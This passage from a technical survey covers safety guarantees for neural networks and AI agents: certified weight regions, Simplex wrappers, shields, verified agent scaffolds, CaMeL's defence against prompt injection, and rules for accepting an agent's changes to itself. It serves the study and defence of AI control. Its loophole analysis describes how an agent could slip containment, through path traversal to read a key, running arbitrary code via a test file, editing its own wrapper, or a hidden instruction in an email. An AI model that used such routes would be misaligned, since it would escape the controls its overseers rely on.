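Such bounds are much harder to get for deeper networks. Suppose each node adds up 100 inputs, with weights of +0.1 or −0.1, and each input is uncertain by r. Interval arithmetic assumes the worst combination and gives the sum an uncertainty of 100 × 0.1 × r, or 10r. Independent errors would partly cancel, leaving a typical error of about r. After four such layers, if no ReLU cuts the range short, the interval is 10,000 times as wide as the original.

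The earlier a weight is in the network, the more layers its interval passes through, so the search can satisfy the constraint most easily by narrowing the early intervals. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues say their method applies in principle to networks of any size, but warn that the early layers of deep networks may become effectively frozen.

### Other certificates for changed weights

InterContiNet also uses boxes, but each task's box must lie inside the previous one. For each new task, it trains the weights at the centre of the box, then takes the widest box around them that fits inside the old one and shrinks it until the certified accuracy is high enough. One theorem in the paper has an inequality the wrong way round, but the guarantee is still sound because the worst case over a smaller box can't be worse than over the larger box that contains it.

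The largest network in those tests was AlexNet, an older image classifier. After five CIFAR-10 tasks, it averaged 72.6% accuracy when given the task each image came from and 19.1% when it had to choose among all ten classes. Training on all the data at once gave 93.1% and 82.7%, respectively. InterContiNet can't use batch normalisation, a common layer type that rescales values using running averages, because nobody can know in advance how those averages will change.

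*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) calculates, without restricting the weights, which ones a training run could reach if somebody altered the data within declared limits. Suppose f(x) = wx starts at w = 0.9 and trains with a learning rate of 0.1 on x = 1, and an attacker can set the desired output anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8. After one step, w is between 0.8 and 0.88. After two, simple interval arithmetic gives 0.704 to 0.88, although the true range is 0.72 to 0.864. The interval is too wide because the calculation treats the weight and its gradient as unrelated, although the gradient increases with the weight. After ten steps, the true range is about 0.36 wide and the interval is about 2.1 wide.

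Exact optimisation can remove most of this slack, but it is much slower. For a classifier with 10 weights and 128 training examples, one of which might have the wrong label, computing simple intervals took 2 seconds and gave a total width of 340. An exact method reduced the width to 15 but took 54 minutes.

The largest case study by Sosnin and colleagues fine-tunes only the dense layers of a self-driving network that predicts steering angles. Their guarantee assumes that the data order, starting weights and training settings stay fixed. If all the weights such a run could reach lie inside a certified box, the update needs no projection.

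Provable repair constructs the update so that it meets the specification. Sotoudeh and Thakur find the smallest change to one layer that corrects a network's output on chosen inputs (*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, 2021). In an ordinary ReLU network, changing a weight alters both the values the network computes and the points where ReLUs switch on. They keep a copy of the old weights to determine which ReLUs are on, and change only the weights used to compute the values. The output then depends linearly on the changes, so a linear program can find the smallest correction.

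A minimal change to the weights can still have odd effects on other inputs. For example, ReLU(wx − 0.5) with w = 1 returns 0.3 at x = 0.8, but suppose it should return at most 0.2. If the old weight still determines where the ReLU switches on (x = 0.5), the repaired value is 0.8w′ − 0.5, and the smallest change that works is w′ = 0.875. But just above x = 0.5 the output now jumps from 0 to about −0.06, and an ordinary ReLU never returns a negative value.

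The method can also repair infinitely many inputs, such as every degree of fog between a clear image and a foggy one. Such a set can be divided into pieces on which the network is linear, so checking the corners of each piece is enough. In practice this works best for sets with one or two dimensions. The largest network Sotoudeh and Thakur describe repairing is SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 weights.

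*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) introduces REASSURE, a method that limits side effects more directly. It adds a small patch network around the faulty region. A theorem guarantees that, with a suitable setting, outputs stay exactly the same in every linear region that doesn't touch the patched one. A later patch also can't break an earlier one. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't provide these guarantees, and fine-tuning the patched network would change the weights the theorem relies on.

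The table compares the methods by what they hold fixed and whether their guarantees survive another update.

| Method | What it holds fixed | Largest network tried | After another update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locally invariant domains | Limits on each weight | ResNet18 and language-model embeddings, with only the classifier retrained | Still valid if the weights stay in the region |
| InterContiNet | Limits on each weight, inside those for earlier tasks | AlexNet | Still valid if the weights stay in the box |
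| Abstract gradient training | Data order, starting weights and training settings | Steering network, with only the dense layers retrained | Needs a new calculation |
| Provable repair | All layers but one, and the ReLU switching | SqueezeNet | Needs a new proof or repair |

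## Wrappers proved safe for any weights

Unlike a certificate for weight updates, a proof about a wrapper doesn't restrict how training changes the weights. But to prevent a crash, a wrapper needs two things that min(f(x), 1) did not: a model of how the world responds to each action, and a safe action to use when it rejects the network's choice. Engineers worked out how to supply both for physical controllers well before anyone wrapped a language model.

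### A safe controller in reserve

The standard design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in the 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) explains it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gets the features of the other. For example, a sorting program can run a fast, unverified routine, check that the result is in order and contains the original items, and fall back on a simple verified routine if the check fails, so the final list is correct whatever the fast routine does.

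In a physical system, an action has to be checked before it is taken. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) pairs a neural controller with a backup controller that provably keeps the system safe when it starts from certain states, called the recoverable region. Before each step, a decision module computes where the network's action would lead, and the backup takes over if the system would leave the recoverable region.

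One example from Phan and colleagues is a small simulated rover whose backup brakes as hard as it can. At its top speed of 0.8 m/s, with braking at 1.6 m/s², the rover stops in 0.2 m. They add a safety distance of 0.2 m, plus 0.01 m for obstacles that stick out between two sensors, so at top speed every sensor must show at least 0.41 m of clear space. For an artificial pancreas, the backup switches off the insulin pump. No controller can take insulin back out of a patient, so the decision module has to reject an excessive dose before the pump delivers it.

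Proving the backup safe can be hard too. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with runtime checks. The backup proposes a plan, and the system accepts a new command only if the command followed by the plan passes the check. Otherwise, the system follows the last plan that passed. Both controllers can therefore be neural networks. In one case study with such networks, the system provably prevented collisions between F-16 aircraft even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

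The Simplex design is still in use. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) bases its run-time protection on it, on the grounds that complete verification of realistic learning systems remains infeasible.

### The braking rule

A car shows what the proof involves. It is travelling at speed v towards an obstacle at distance d. Every T seconds, a wrapper either gives the network control for the next T seconds or applies the brakes. The network can accelerate by at most A, and full braking slows the car by at least b. The wrapper lets the network act only if

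d ≥ vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b)

The first two terms give the distance the car covers if the network applies full acceleration. The last term is the stopping distance from the speed the car has reached by then. With v = 10 m/s, A = 2 m/s², T = 0.1 s and b = 5 m/s², the three terms are 1, 0.01 and 10.4 m, so the car needs 11.4 m.

The proof is an induction on the statement d ≥ v²/(2b), which means that the car can still stop in time.

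1. The statement has to be true at the start.
2. If the network acts, full acceleration is the worst it can do, since anything gentler covers less ground and leaves the car slower. The rule leaves enough room to stop even then.
3. If the wrapper brakes, every metre the car travels takes one metre off d and at least one metre off the stopping distance, so the statement stays true.

The network's weights appear nowhere in this argument, so retraining leaves the proof as it was.

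The rule can be stricter than it needs to be. If the car is 11 m away and the network proposes to decelerate at 3 m/s², the wrapper still brakes at full force, because the rule requires 11.4 m. A wrapper that used the proposed acceleration of −3 m/s² in place of A in the formula would require only 10.4 m and would let the network continue. This rule interferes less, and the same proof works for it as long as the car carries out the proposed action accurately.

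Suppose the road is wet and the brakes can slow the car at only 4 m/s². The car needs 14.0 m, but the wrapper still uses 11.4 m. At 11.5 m it lets the network accelerate. A tenth of a second later, the car has about 10.5 m left but needs 13.0 m to stop, and it hits the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s. The wrapper did what the theorem required, but the theorem assumed that the braking deceleration b was at least 5 m/s².

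### Shields

Stopping distance has a simple formula. For systems without one, a computer can sometimes work out which actions are safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) does this by treating safety as a game between the controller and its environment.

One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, while between 0 and 1 litres a second flow out. After the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for three seconds. The tank must never overflow or run dry. In the game, the controller chooses whether to open the valve, and the environment chooses any flows within the limits. An algorithm finds all the states from which the controller can avoid failure forever, whatever the environment does. The shield then blocks any action that could lead out of those states.

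This shield won't open the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. It also keeps an open valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres with the valve closed. The game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can let the learner choose and replace the action if it is unsafe. Replacement also works for a finished network that was trained without the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields block an action only when some behaviour consistent with the model could then lead to a violation. This second theorem is useful because a shield could be safe and still block more actions than necessary.

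Both theorems depend on the model. If the inflow can reach 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres can add 9 litres and flood the tank. In the game, any behaviour outside the model counts as a win for the controller, so the algorithm does not guard against it.

### From a network proof to a wrapper proof

Some safety proofs for physical systems do need a fact about the network. In Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues' *Vehicle*, a car has to stay on a road 6 units wide in a changing crosswind. The wind shifts by at most 1 unit per time step, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25. A proof in Agda, a proof assistant, shows that the car stays on the road if the controller has one property. Whenever the current reading x and the previous reading y are both within 3.25 of the centre, the controller's output u must satisfy

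−1.25 < u + 2x − y < 1.25

A neural-network verifier then checks that the trained network has this property. The Agda proof holds for any controller with the property, so it doesn't need to be redone after retraining, but the verifier has to check the network again.

In this case a wrapper could make the check unnecessary. The property only limits u to a range around y − 2x, and that range is never empty. A line of code that moved any u outside the range to the nearest value just inside it would guarantee the property the Agda proof needs, whatever the weights. This would override the network only when its output fell outside the range, where the proof would not have applied anyway.

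The same method works whenever the required property restricts each output separately and the code can compute an allowed value. It fails for properties that compare outputs on different inputs, such as local robustness, because the wrapper receives only one input at a time.

### Training inside the wrapper

Researchers have tested controllers that keep learning inside a wrapper. Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning, in which the learner tries actions and receives rewards.

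Phan and colleagues ran their rover from 10,000 random starting points, and the backup took over in 456 of the runs. While the backup was in control, the system kept computing the actions the network would have chosen and trained the network on them, with a large penalty for unsafe ones. None of the resulting 70,974 weight updates required a new proof. They then tested the network without the wrapper from 1,000 starting points.

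| | Before the updates | After 70,974 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended with an unsafe proposal | 100 | 8 |
| Runs that ran out of time | 35 | 22 |
| Runs that reached the target | 865 | 970 |

The updates made the network safer and more useful, but eight failures remained, so the wrapper is still needed. For the artificial pancreas, 61 updates reduced the number of unsafe runs from 1,000 in 1,000 to none. That result covers only a sample of runs, whereas the wrapper's guarantee covers every recoverable state.

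A network trained with a wrapper can also come to depend on it. In a test where a controller had to keep an inverted pendulum upright, Phan and colleagues replaced each unsafe action with the backup's action and trained the network only on the replacements. Without the wrapper, the resulting networks made an unsafe proposal in every one of 1,000 runs, because they had never been trained on the consequences of unsafe actions. Networks penalized for their unsafe proposals made none.

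But penalties have a drawback too. In one of the grid worlds that Alshiekh and colleagues tested, a robot had to visit two regions without hitting a moving opponent. Learners penalized for each corrected action settled on a longer path than necessary. Only a learner that gave the shield three ranked actions, and was not penalized for corrections, found the best path. Their shielded learners tended to learn faster than unshielded ones, and in a driving simulation the shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield must stay on after training whether or not the learner is penalized.

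In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), Fulton and Platzer trained an adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the car in front. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checked a rule much like the braking rule, and the wrapper let the learner choose only actions the rule allows. The learner stored its estimates in a table instead of a neural network, but the proof would cover either. After 100,000 training steps, Fulton and Platzer tested the learned behaviour from 12,848 starting states.

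| | Crashed | Fell too far behind | Kept a steady distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained inside the wrapper | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Trained without it | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

In Fulton and Platzer's table, the wrapped learner fell behind more than five times as often as the unwrapped one, although they write that it did so less often. The wrapper turned crashes into failures of another kind, but it also raised the number of good outcomes more than sixfold, to just under 4% of the total. Fulton and Platzer point out that a car that always increases the gap would satisfy the safety theorem.

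### When the physical model is wrong

A wrapper fails when its model is wrong, as the wet road showed. Fulton and Platzer try to catch such errors by adding a model monitor to the controller monitor. The controller monitor tests whether the proved rule allows an action, and the model monitor tests whether the car then moved as the equations predict. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), a method called ModelPlex derives both monitors from the proof, and a chain of theorem provers can extend the guarantee to the executable program.

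The model monitor may detect the error too late. While the car accelerates towards the obstacle, its motion doesn't show that the brakes are weak. The first evidence comes when the car starts to brake, and by then it is 10.5 m from the obstacle and needs 13.0 m to stop.

It is also hard to decide what to do after a mismatch, since the proof no longer identifies the safe actions. In the 2018 method, the wrapper stops filtering and lets the learner try any action. Fulton and Platzer tested this by giving each step a 5% chance of suddenly moving the cars two units closer together. Between 3 and 7 starting states then led to a crash, depending on the length of training, compared with more than 10,000 for the unwrapped learner. When they raised the chance to 50%, 41 starting states led to a crash. Rewarding the learner for returning to conditions that the model describes reduced this number to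 34.

These numbers are low, but the pendulum experiment suggests that a network trained only on filtered actions may be most dangerous when the filter switches off.

Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, use several models at once. The wrapper allows only actions that are safe under all of them and discards any model that the car's motion contradicts. Suppose the candidates for b are 4, 5 and 6 m/s². At first the network needs at least 14.0 m of clear road before it may act. If the car tests its brakes far from any obstacle and measures 5 m/s², the wrapper discards the other two models and the requirement drops to 11.4 m. The method can also choose actions to help tell the models apart, provided those actions are safe under every remaining model.

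In their cruise-control experiment, the car's response to its controls varied by an unknown factor. Over 1,000 training episodes, the new method had no crashes, compared with 204 for the 2018 method. The researchers had translated the monitors used in the experiments into Python by hand, so the verified chain did not cover those monitors.

The safety theorem assumes that the initial set contains an accurate model. If the true value of b is 3, the car needs more than 18 m to stop, and the wrapper may let it come too close. Braking then contradicts all three models and leaves the set empty. The published algorithm allows an action if it is safe under every remaining model, so when no models remain, it allows every action. A sensible implementation would brake instead, but no theorem would guarantee that braking was enough.

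### An agent as a source of arbitrary actions

Agent software avoids some of these problems because its environment is partly a program. Although nobody has equations for how deleting a file will affect a company, the code that deletes it is available to read. Moon and Varshney use this in containment verification, which proves that a scaffold enforces a policy whatever the model outputs.

The approach starts from an action type, a fixed list of the kinds of action an agent can request and their arguments, such as the path for a file read. In Dafny, Moon and Varshney declare the model as a method that returns an action but has no body. Dafny therefore has no information about which action the method will return, so a proof must hold for all of them. This covers a model that makes mistakes, a retrained model, and a model that has read the scaffold's source code and searches for a way to bypass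 it.

The scaffold responds to each action with a boundary event, which is either an effect on the outside world or, if the scaffold rejects the action, no effect. The policy is a formula Π(s, a, e, s′), where a is the action, e is the event, and s and s′ are the scaffold's states before and after. The theorem shows that

Π(sᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) holds at every step i, for every sequence of actions a₀, a₁, a₂, …

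It has two main assumptions, and Dafny checks both:

- A simple abstract machine obeys the policy for every sequence of actions.
- The detailed model of the scaffold refines the abstract machine. Their starting states match, and for each step the detailed model can take, the abstract machine has a matching step on the same action. If the abstract step obeys the policy, so does the detailed one.

The proof goes through the steps in order. The two machines start in matching states, and each detailed step has a corresponding abstract step that satisfies the policy and leaves the states matching again. Rejected actions need a corresponding abstract step too, so the theorem covers everything the scaffold emits.

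Applying the theorem to a running agent also requires assuming that every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the action type and appears in the model as an event. Moon and Varshney call this assumption effect exclusivity, and Dafny can't check it. If the agent's process can open a network connection directly, or edit the scaffold's files, the theorem doesn't cover what happens next. The trusted base also includes the code that turns the model's text into a typed action, the policy, and Dafny's compiler.

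### The PocketFlow proof

Moon and Varshney tried the method on PocketFlow, a very small framework for building agents. Their interface has four action types. The policy lets the agent read files only under a chosen workspace folder and call only the tools on an allowlist, and it limits the number of steps the agent can take.

Language models wrote the specifications and proofs in an automated pipeline, which ran four times on two example agents and used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens per run. Dafny accepted all the final proofs, taking between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds to check each path through the agent's graph of steps. The checking time depends on the scaffold's code and the number of action types, so replacing the agent's model with one a thousand times as large wouldn't increase it.

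The proof covers a formal model of the scaffold. Dafny translates the verified source into Python. When Moon and Varshney tested the Python with a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events. They state that the theorem does not extend to the running Python and that their model leaves out concurrency, timing and hardware.

Even a short policy can have a loophole. The published lemma requires every recorded path to start with the workspace's path. If the workspace is /work, the path /work/../private/key meets this requirement, but an operating system reads ".." as "go up one folder" and opens /private/key, which is outside the workspace. Unless other code simplifies the path first, the agent can read the key without violating the lemma.

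### A specification that was true of an empty list

The pipeline had safeguards against bad specifications. The model that wrote the safety property normally didn't see the scaffold's code, so it couldn't just describe what the code already did. Each specification also had to pass three tests: Dafny had to parse it, the proof had to fail when the pipeline removed most of the main invariant, and the proof had to fail when a language model introduced a plausible mistake.

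One specification passed all three tests but protected nothing. The second example agent retrieves documents, and its important rule is to read only those on an allowlist. The pipeline's template for safety properties had a list called tool_calls, in which every entry had to be an allowed tool, but it had no field for documents.

Moon and Varshney also ran the pipeline with the code visible. Reading a document isn't a tool call in that code, so the language model left tool_calls unchanged at every step, and the list stayed empty. "Every entry in the list is an allowed tool" is true of an empty list, so Dafny accepted the proof, although no condition in it restricted which documents the agent could read. When the code was hidden, the language model had recorded each document as if it were a tool call, so the requirement applied to those entries.

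The three tests missed the problem because they altered other parts of the proof. Moon and Varshney propose a further test, which checks that each safety property applies to something in at least one reachable state. This would catch an empty list, but not the /work/../private/key problem, where the list has entries and all of them satisfy the wrong condition.

### CaMeL, AgentSpec and VeriGuard

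Moon and Varshney contrast their method with three systems that protect agents without verifying the scaffold as a whole.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, a defense against instructions that an attacker hides in an email or web page. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model extracts information from untrusted text but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks a policy before each tool call.

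Suppose a user asks the agent to send a report to the address in Bob's latest email. Hidden text in the email can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program wasn't given the email. The text could still change the address. The interpreter records that the address came from an untrusted source, so a policy can block the message or require the user to confirm it. A rule that checks each action separately would allow the message, because reading the email and sending the report are each permitted.

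On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks and attacks, an agent with CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended one. Debenedetti and colleagues describe this as provable security, but their argument is based on the design, and the interpreter has no machine-checked proof. The argument also assumes that the first model tries to do what the user asked. If a weight update makes that model malicious, it can write a harmful program. The policy checks would still apply whatever the weights are, but the protection against unwanted steps depends on the first model's weights.

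AgentSpec (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) is a small language for safety rules. Each rule specifies an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking the user. The system enforces the rules without proving anything about them. In tests it prevented more than 90% of unsafe actions by coding agents and added only milliseconds of delay. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules for household robots, they caught 71% of the hazards, and about one alarm in 22 was false. Another possible response is to have the agent's language model reconsider its action, and a rule that relies on this has no guarantee once the weights change.

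VeriGuard (Miculicich and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn the user's safety requirements into formal constraints and write a policy program that enforces them. A verifier proves that the program meets the constraints, and the program then checks each action before the agent carries it out. A constraint that is true of an empty list would be as harmful here as in PocketFlow. The proof also doesn't show that the program is useful. A program that rejects every action satisfies any constraint of the form "never allow X", so developers have to measure how many legitimate tasks their program blocks.

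| System | Covered by a machine-checked proof | Enforced without one |
|---|---|---|
| Containment verification | Every event in the modelled scaffold obeys the policy | That no effect bypasses the action type |
| CaMeL | Nothing | Tracking of data and policy checks before tool calls |
| AgentSpec | Nothing | Rules written by people or language models |
| VeriGuard | The policy program meets its constraints | The call to that program before each action |

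CaMeL's loss of 7 percentage points is the clearest measurement of how much such protection reduces usefulness. Moon and Varshney measured checking time and tokens, but not how many tasks an agent completes under their policy. The systems' results come from different tasks and threats, so they can't show which system best balances protection and usefulness.

### What the boundary leaves out

A containment proof can cover a property only if a formula can decide it from the action, its arguments, the event and the scaffold's recorded state. A formula can check whether an email's recipient is on a list, but not whether the email is true. Moon and Varshney explicitly exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation.

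The proof also doesn't cover whether a permitted action is a good one. An agent that may pay approved suppliers can pay the wrong one. Limits on arguments and totals can still cap the damage. If each payment is at most £100 and the scaffold allows five a day, the proof guarantees that the agent can't spend more than £500 a day, however badly it was trained. Similarly, the braking rule prevents a collision even if the network drives badly.

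Such limits work because each action has a narrow, known effect. Adding an action that runs any shell command removes that advantage, and Moon and Varshney point out that the guarantee then depends on what the shell itself allows. The policy may still restrict file reads to the workspace, but the command "cat /private/key" prints a file without using the read action. To enforce the policy, the scaffold would have to predict what an arbitrary command will do, which Rice's theorem rules out in general.

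The same thing can happen without a shell. Suppose the allowlist contains a tool that runs the project's tests, and the agent may edit files in the workspace. The agent can then run any program by writing it into a test file and running the tests, and each of these actions obeys the policy. Anyone writing an action type therefore has to consider what the actions can do in combination, including whether they can change the wrapper.

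Coding agents are useful largely because they can run programs, so a narrow interface would remove much of their value. Their developers can instead run the whole process in a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections it can reach. Moon and Varshney recommend combining a sandbox with a verified scaffold, but note that engineers audit production sandboxes rather than prove them correct. They cite Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that let an ordinary program gain full control of the machine and had existed for nearly a decade when it became public in April 2026.

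## Rules for accepting an agent's changes to itself

A proof about a wrapper applies only while the wrapper's code stays the same. An agent that can edit files may be able to edit its wrapper, its prompts, its tools and, if it has access to training code, its weights. Such an agent needs a rule for which changes take effect. A very strict rule requires a proof that the change is an improvement.

### The Gödel machine

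*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites. It starts with an ordinary problem solver, which acts in the world and collects rewards, and a proof searcher, which looks for rewrites and for proofs that they are worth making. The program is designed to maximise its utility u, typically its expected total reward over the rest of its life.

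The proofs start from six kinds of axioms, which the designer writes into the program:

- **Hardware:** how each instruction changes the machine's memory.
- **Rewards:** which inputs count as rewards, and what each computation or action costs.
- **Environment:** what the designer knows about how the world responds to the program's outputs.
- **Mathematics:** arithmetic, probability and the handling of strings.
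- **Initial state:** the program's own starting code.
- **Utility:** the formula for u.

The searcher tries out short programs called proof techniques. A proof technique can add an axiom to a proof, apply a rule of inference or propose a rewrite, but it has no instruction for adding an invalid step. Another instruction, check(), tests whether the last line of the proof is a target theorem, which has this form:

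u(switch on at time t₁) > u(switch off at time t₁)

Only the check() instruction can turn the switch on, and it does so if the last line has the right form and t₁ has not yet passed. The machine then transfers control to the rewrite. Otherwise, it keeps its current program, which continues to search.

The comparison with further search stops the machine from accepting the first small improvement it finds. Suppose rewrite A would add 5 to the expected reward but would prevent a later rewrite B, which would add 8 and which the searcher was about to find. Keeping the current program then has a higher expected reward than installing A, so the target theorem for A is false. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, meaning that starting it has a higher expected reward than waiting for an alternative.

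He assumes only that the axioms are consistent, but the conclusion holds only if they are also true. Suppose one axiom states that pressing a lever earns 3 points, when it actually earns nothing. The axioms could still be consistent, and the machine could prove that it should rewrite itself to press the lever forever. The braking rule failed on a wet road for the same reason.

The search can also take far too long. Schmidhuber proves that his search method is as fast as the best proof technique up to a constant factor, but that factor can be huge. If the language has ten instructions and the technique is 20 instructions long, the factor is about 10²⁰. At a billion steps a second, the search would take more than 3,000 years for every step the technique takes. The machine could later rewrite its searcher to be faster, but it would first have to use the slow one to find a proof that justifies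 the change.

### A target theorem for a gradient step

If the proposed rewrite is a weight update from θ to θ' = θ − η∇L(θ), the target theorem is that the agent can expect more reward over the rest of its life if it installs θ' at t₁ than if it keeps θ and continues to search. Proving that the training code computes ∇L correctly is only a very small part of proving this theorem.

The target theorem can be easy to prove for the toy network f(x) = wx. Suppose the reward is the negative squared error and an axiom states that the desired output is always 1.2x. The squared error is then (w − 1.2)²x², and moving w from 0.9 to 0.915 lowers it for every x except 0. If the update uses almost no resources and the search continues afterwards, a few more lines complete the proof. But a designer who could write that axiom could have set w to 1.2 without any training.

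Without the axiom, the machine has only some examples, and it must use its assumptions about probability to work out whether a lower loss on those examples means more reward later. For a language model, this would require a probability model of all the requests users might send and a proof about how a network with billions of weights would answer them. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) say the practical difficulty is obtaining such a model and proof. They don't see formal proof and randomness as inherently in conflict.

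The target theorem also covers only what the utility formula measures. In the toy example, the machine could prove that moving w all the way to 1.2 is worthwhile, although this makes f(x) ≤ 1 false.

### The Löbian obstacle

A logical problem arises when the rewritten program will itself approve further rewrites. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this problem the Löbian obstacle in 2013, and the post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* announced their work on it. A tiling agent approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, which approve similar agents in turn.

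Suppose a parent agent takes an action only if it can prove in a theory T that the action is safe. It considers building a child that follows the same rule with the same T. The parent can prove that if the child takes action b, then T proves "b is safe". To approve the child, the parent must infer from this that b is safe. For one particular b, it could look for a proof itself. But the child is meant to find actions the parent hasn't thought of, so the parent must be able to make this inference for every b.

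Löb's theorem blocks the step. If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T already proves φ. The proof uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ".
2. Add "φ is false" to T as an axiom. The extended theory proves that T does not prove φ.
3. In doing so it proves its own consistency, because a contradiction derived from "φ is false" would amount to a proof of φ in T.
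4. By Gödel's theorem, the extended theory must be inconsistent, so T proves φ.

Let φ be "b is safe". If the parent could take the step for every b, T would prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones.

The parent can still approve a child that uses a weaker theory. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, and let T₂ extend T₁ in the same way. An agent that reasons in T₂ can trust a child that reasons in T₁, and the child can trust a grandchild that reasons in T₀. But each generation can prove less than the one before, even though the system is supposed to be improving.

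Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's reply, parametric polymorphism, lets every generation run the same code. The agent reasons about an unspecified number κ and accepts its successor's conclusions with κ − 1 in place of κ. Whether this removes the limit is disputed. In the discussion *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, one view is that the chain is still effectively finite, because some agent will discover that κ has run out. The counterargument is that no agent ever discovers anything about κ, so each can build a successor.

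Another reply is to give up certainty. Löb's theorem is about proof, so it doesn't stop an agent from being 99.9% confident in its successor's conclusions. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits this point to Stuart Armstrong. He did not show that such agents would approve successors like themselves, but the paper sketches results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

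### Proof-carrying code

The most practical reply is to keep the proof checker fixed. Proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s, works this way. A supplier who wants to run a program on somebody else's computer sends it with a proof that it meets the host's safety policy, for instance that it accesses only its own part of memory. A small checker on the host checks the proof against the code received, and the host runs the code only if the proof is valid.

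The supplier has to find the proof, which may be hard, but checking it is usually quick. The host doesn't have to trust the supplier. If an attacker alters the code in transit, either the proof fails the check or the altered code still meets the policy.

A self-modifying agent can take the supplier's role by proposing a new tool or a new version of its scaffold with a proof attached. A checker that the agent can't edit then decides whether to accept the change. Löb's theorem is no obstacle here, because the checker doesn't have to prove its own soundness. That soundness is part of the trusted base, and every later version of the agent has to go through the same checker. The drawback is that the agent can never improve the checker or the policy.

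The agent could also submit a proof with new weights, but it would first have to find one, which is the hard problem of verifying a network. Verification is easy only if somebody has already certified a region of weight space, because the checker then just tests whether the new weights lie inside that region.

### Accepting changes by benchmark score

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) replaces the proof with a test. It is a coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold while the weights of its language model stay frozen. It tests each new version on coding tasks, keeps the working versions in an archive, and picks from them to modify further, favouring those with high scores. Its developers reported that its success rate rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from GitHub, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.

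These large gains did not require anyone to axiomatise the world. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) point out in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that the system still depends on outside benchmarks and human-designed criteria.

A benchmark score is also noisy evidence for accepting any one change. Suppose an agent solves half of all tasks and tries 80 edits, none of which affects its performance. If each edited version is tested on 200 new tasks, the best of the 80 will score about 58% or 59% on average, by luck. A system that adopted it would record a gain of 8 or 9 percentage points without any real improvement.

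The scoring program can also be wrong. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, wrote their own scorer for SWE-bench tasks and tried it on patches known to be correct. It rejected 23 of the first 50. They found five causes, fixed the two that affected several tasks, and rebuilt their set of tasks before running the experiment.

### A budget for errors

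Wu and colleagues keep the benchmark but add a statistical certificate. In their Statistical Gödel Machine, every version s has a utility U(s), its average score on examples drawn from a fixed distribution, each scored between 0 and 1. A proposed version replaces the current one only if a test on fresh examples shows that its utility is higher.

Each test can go wrong by chance, and a long run involves many tests. At a 5% error rate per test, 100 useless proposals would lead to about five false acceptances. Wu and colleagues therefore set a budget δ for the whole run and give attempt k only a share of it, for example

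αₖ = δ/(k(k + 1))

The shares for the first three attempts are δ/2, δ/6 and δ/12. Because 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the shares of the first K attempts add up to δ(1 − 1/(K + 1)), which is below δ for every K. The chance that at least one test goes wrong is at most the sum of the separate chances. With δ = 0.05, the system therefore has at least a 95% chance of never accepting a change that fails to improve it.

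The theorem depends on how the system runs the tests. It must fix the candidate before it draws the test examples, and it must count failed attempts as well as successful ones. The version it installs must be the one it tested, and the definition of utility must stay the same throughout.

The agent also must not be able to change the evaluator, the test data or the record of the remaining budget. Wu and colleagues call these the protected verification layer. This layer has the same role as the checker in proof-carrying code, and the agent can improve everything else.

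### How many samples a certificate takes

Hoeffding's inequality, which set the margins for certified weight regions, also gives the number of samples. To estimate an average score between 0 and 1 to within ε on one side, with error probability α, a test needs

n = ln(1/α)/(2ε²)

For ε = 0.01 and α = 0.01, about 23,000 samples are needed. If the whole run has an error budget of 0.05, later attempts get smaller shares of it and need more samples.

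If the test compares two versions on the same examples, as Wu and colleagues do, it needs four times as many samples. This is because the difference between two scores can be anywhere from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as that of a single score.

| Attempt | Permitted error | Samples for one score | Samples for a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
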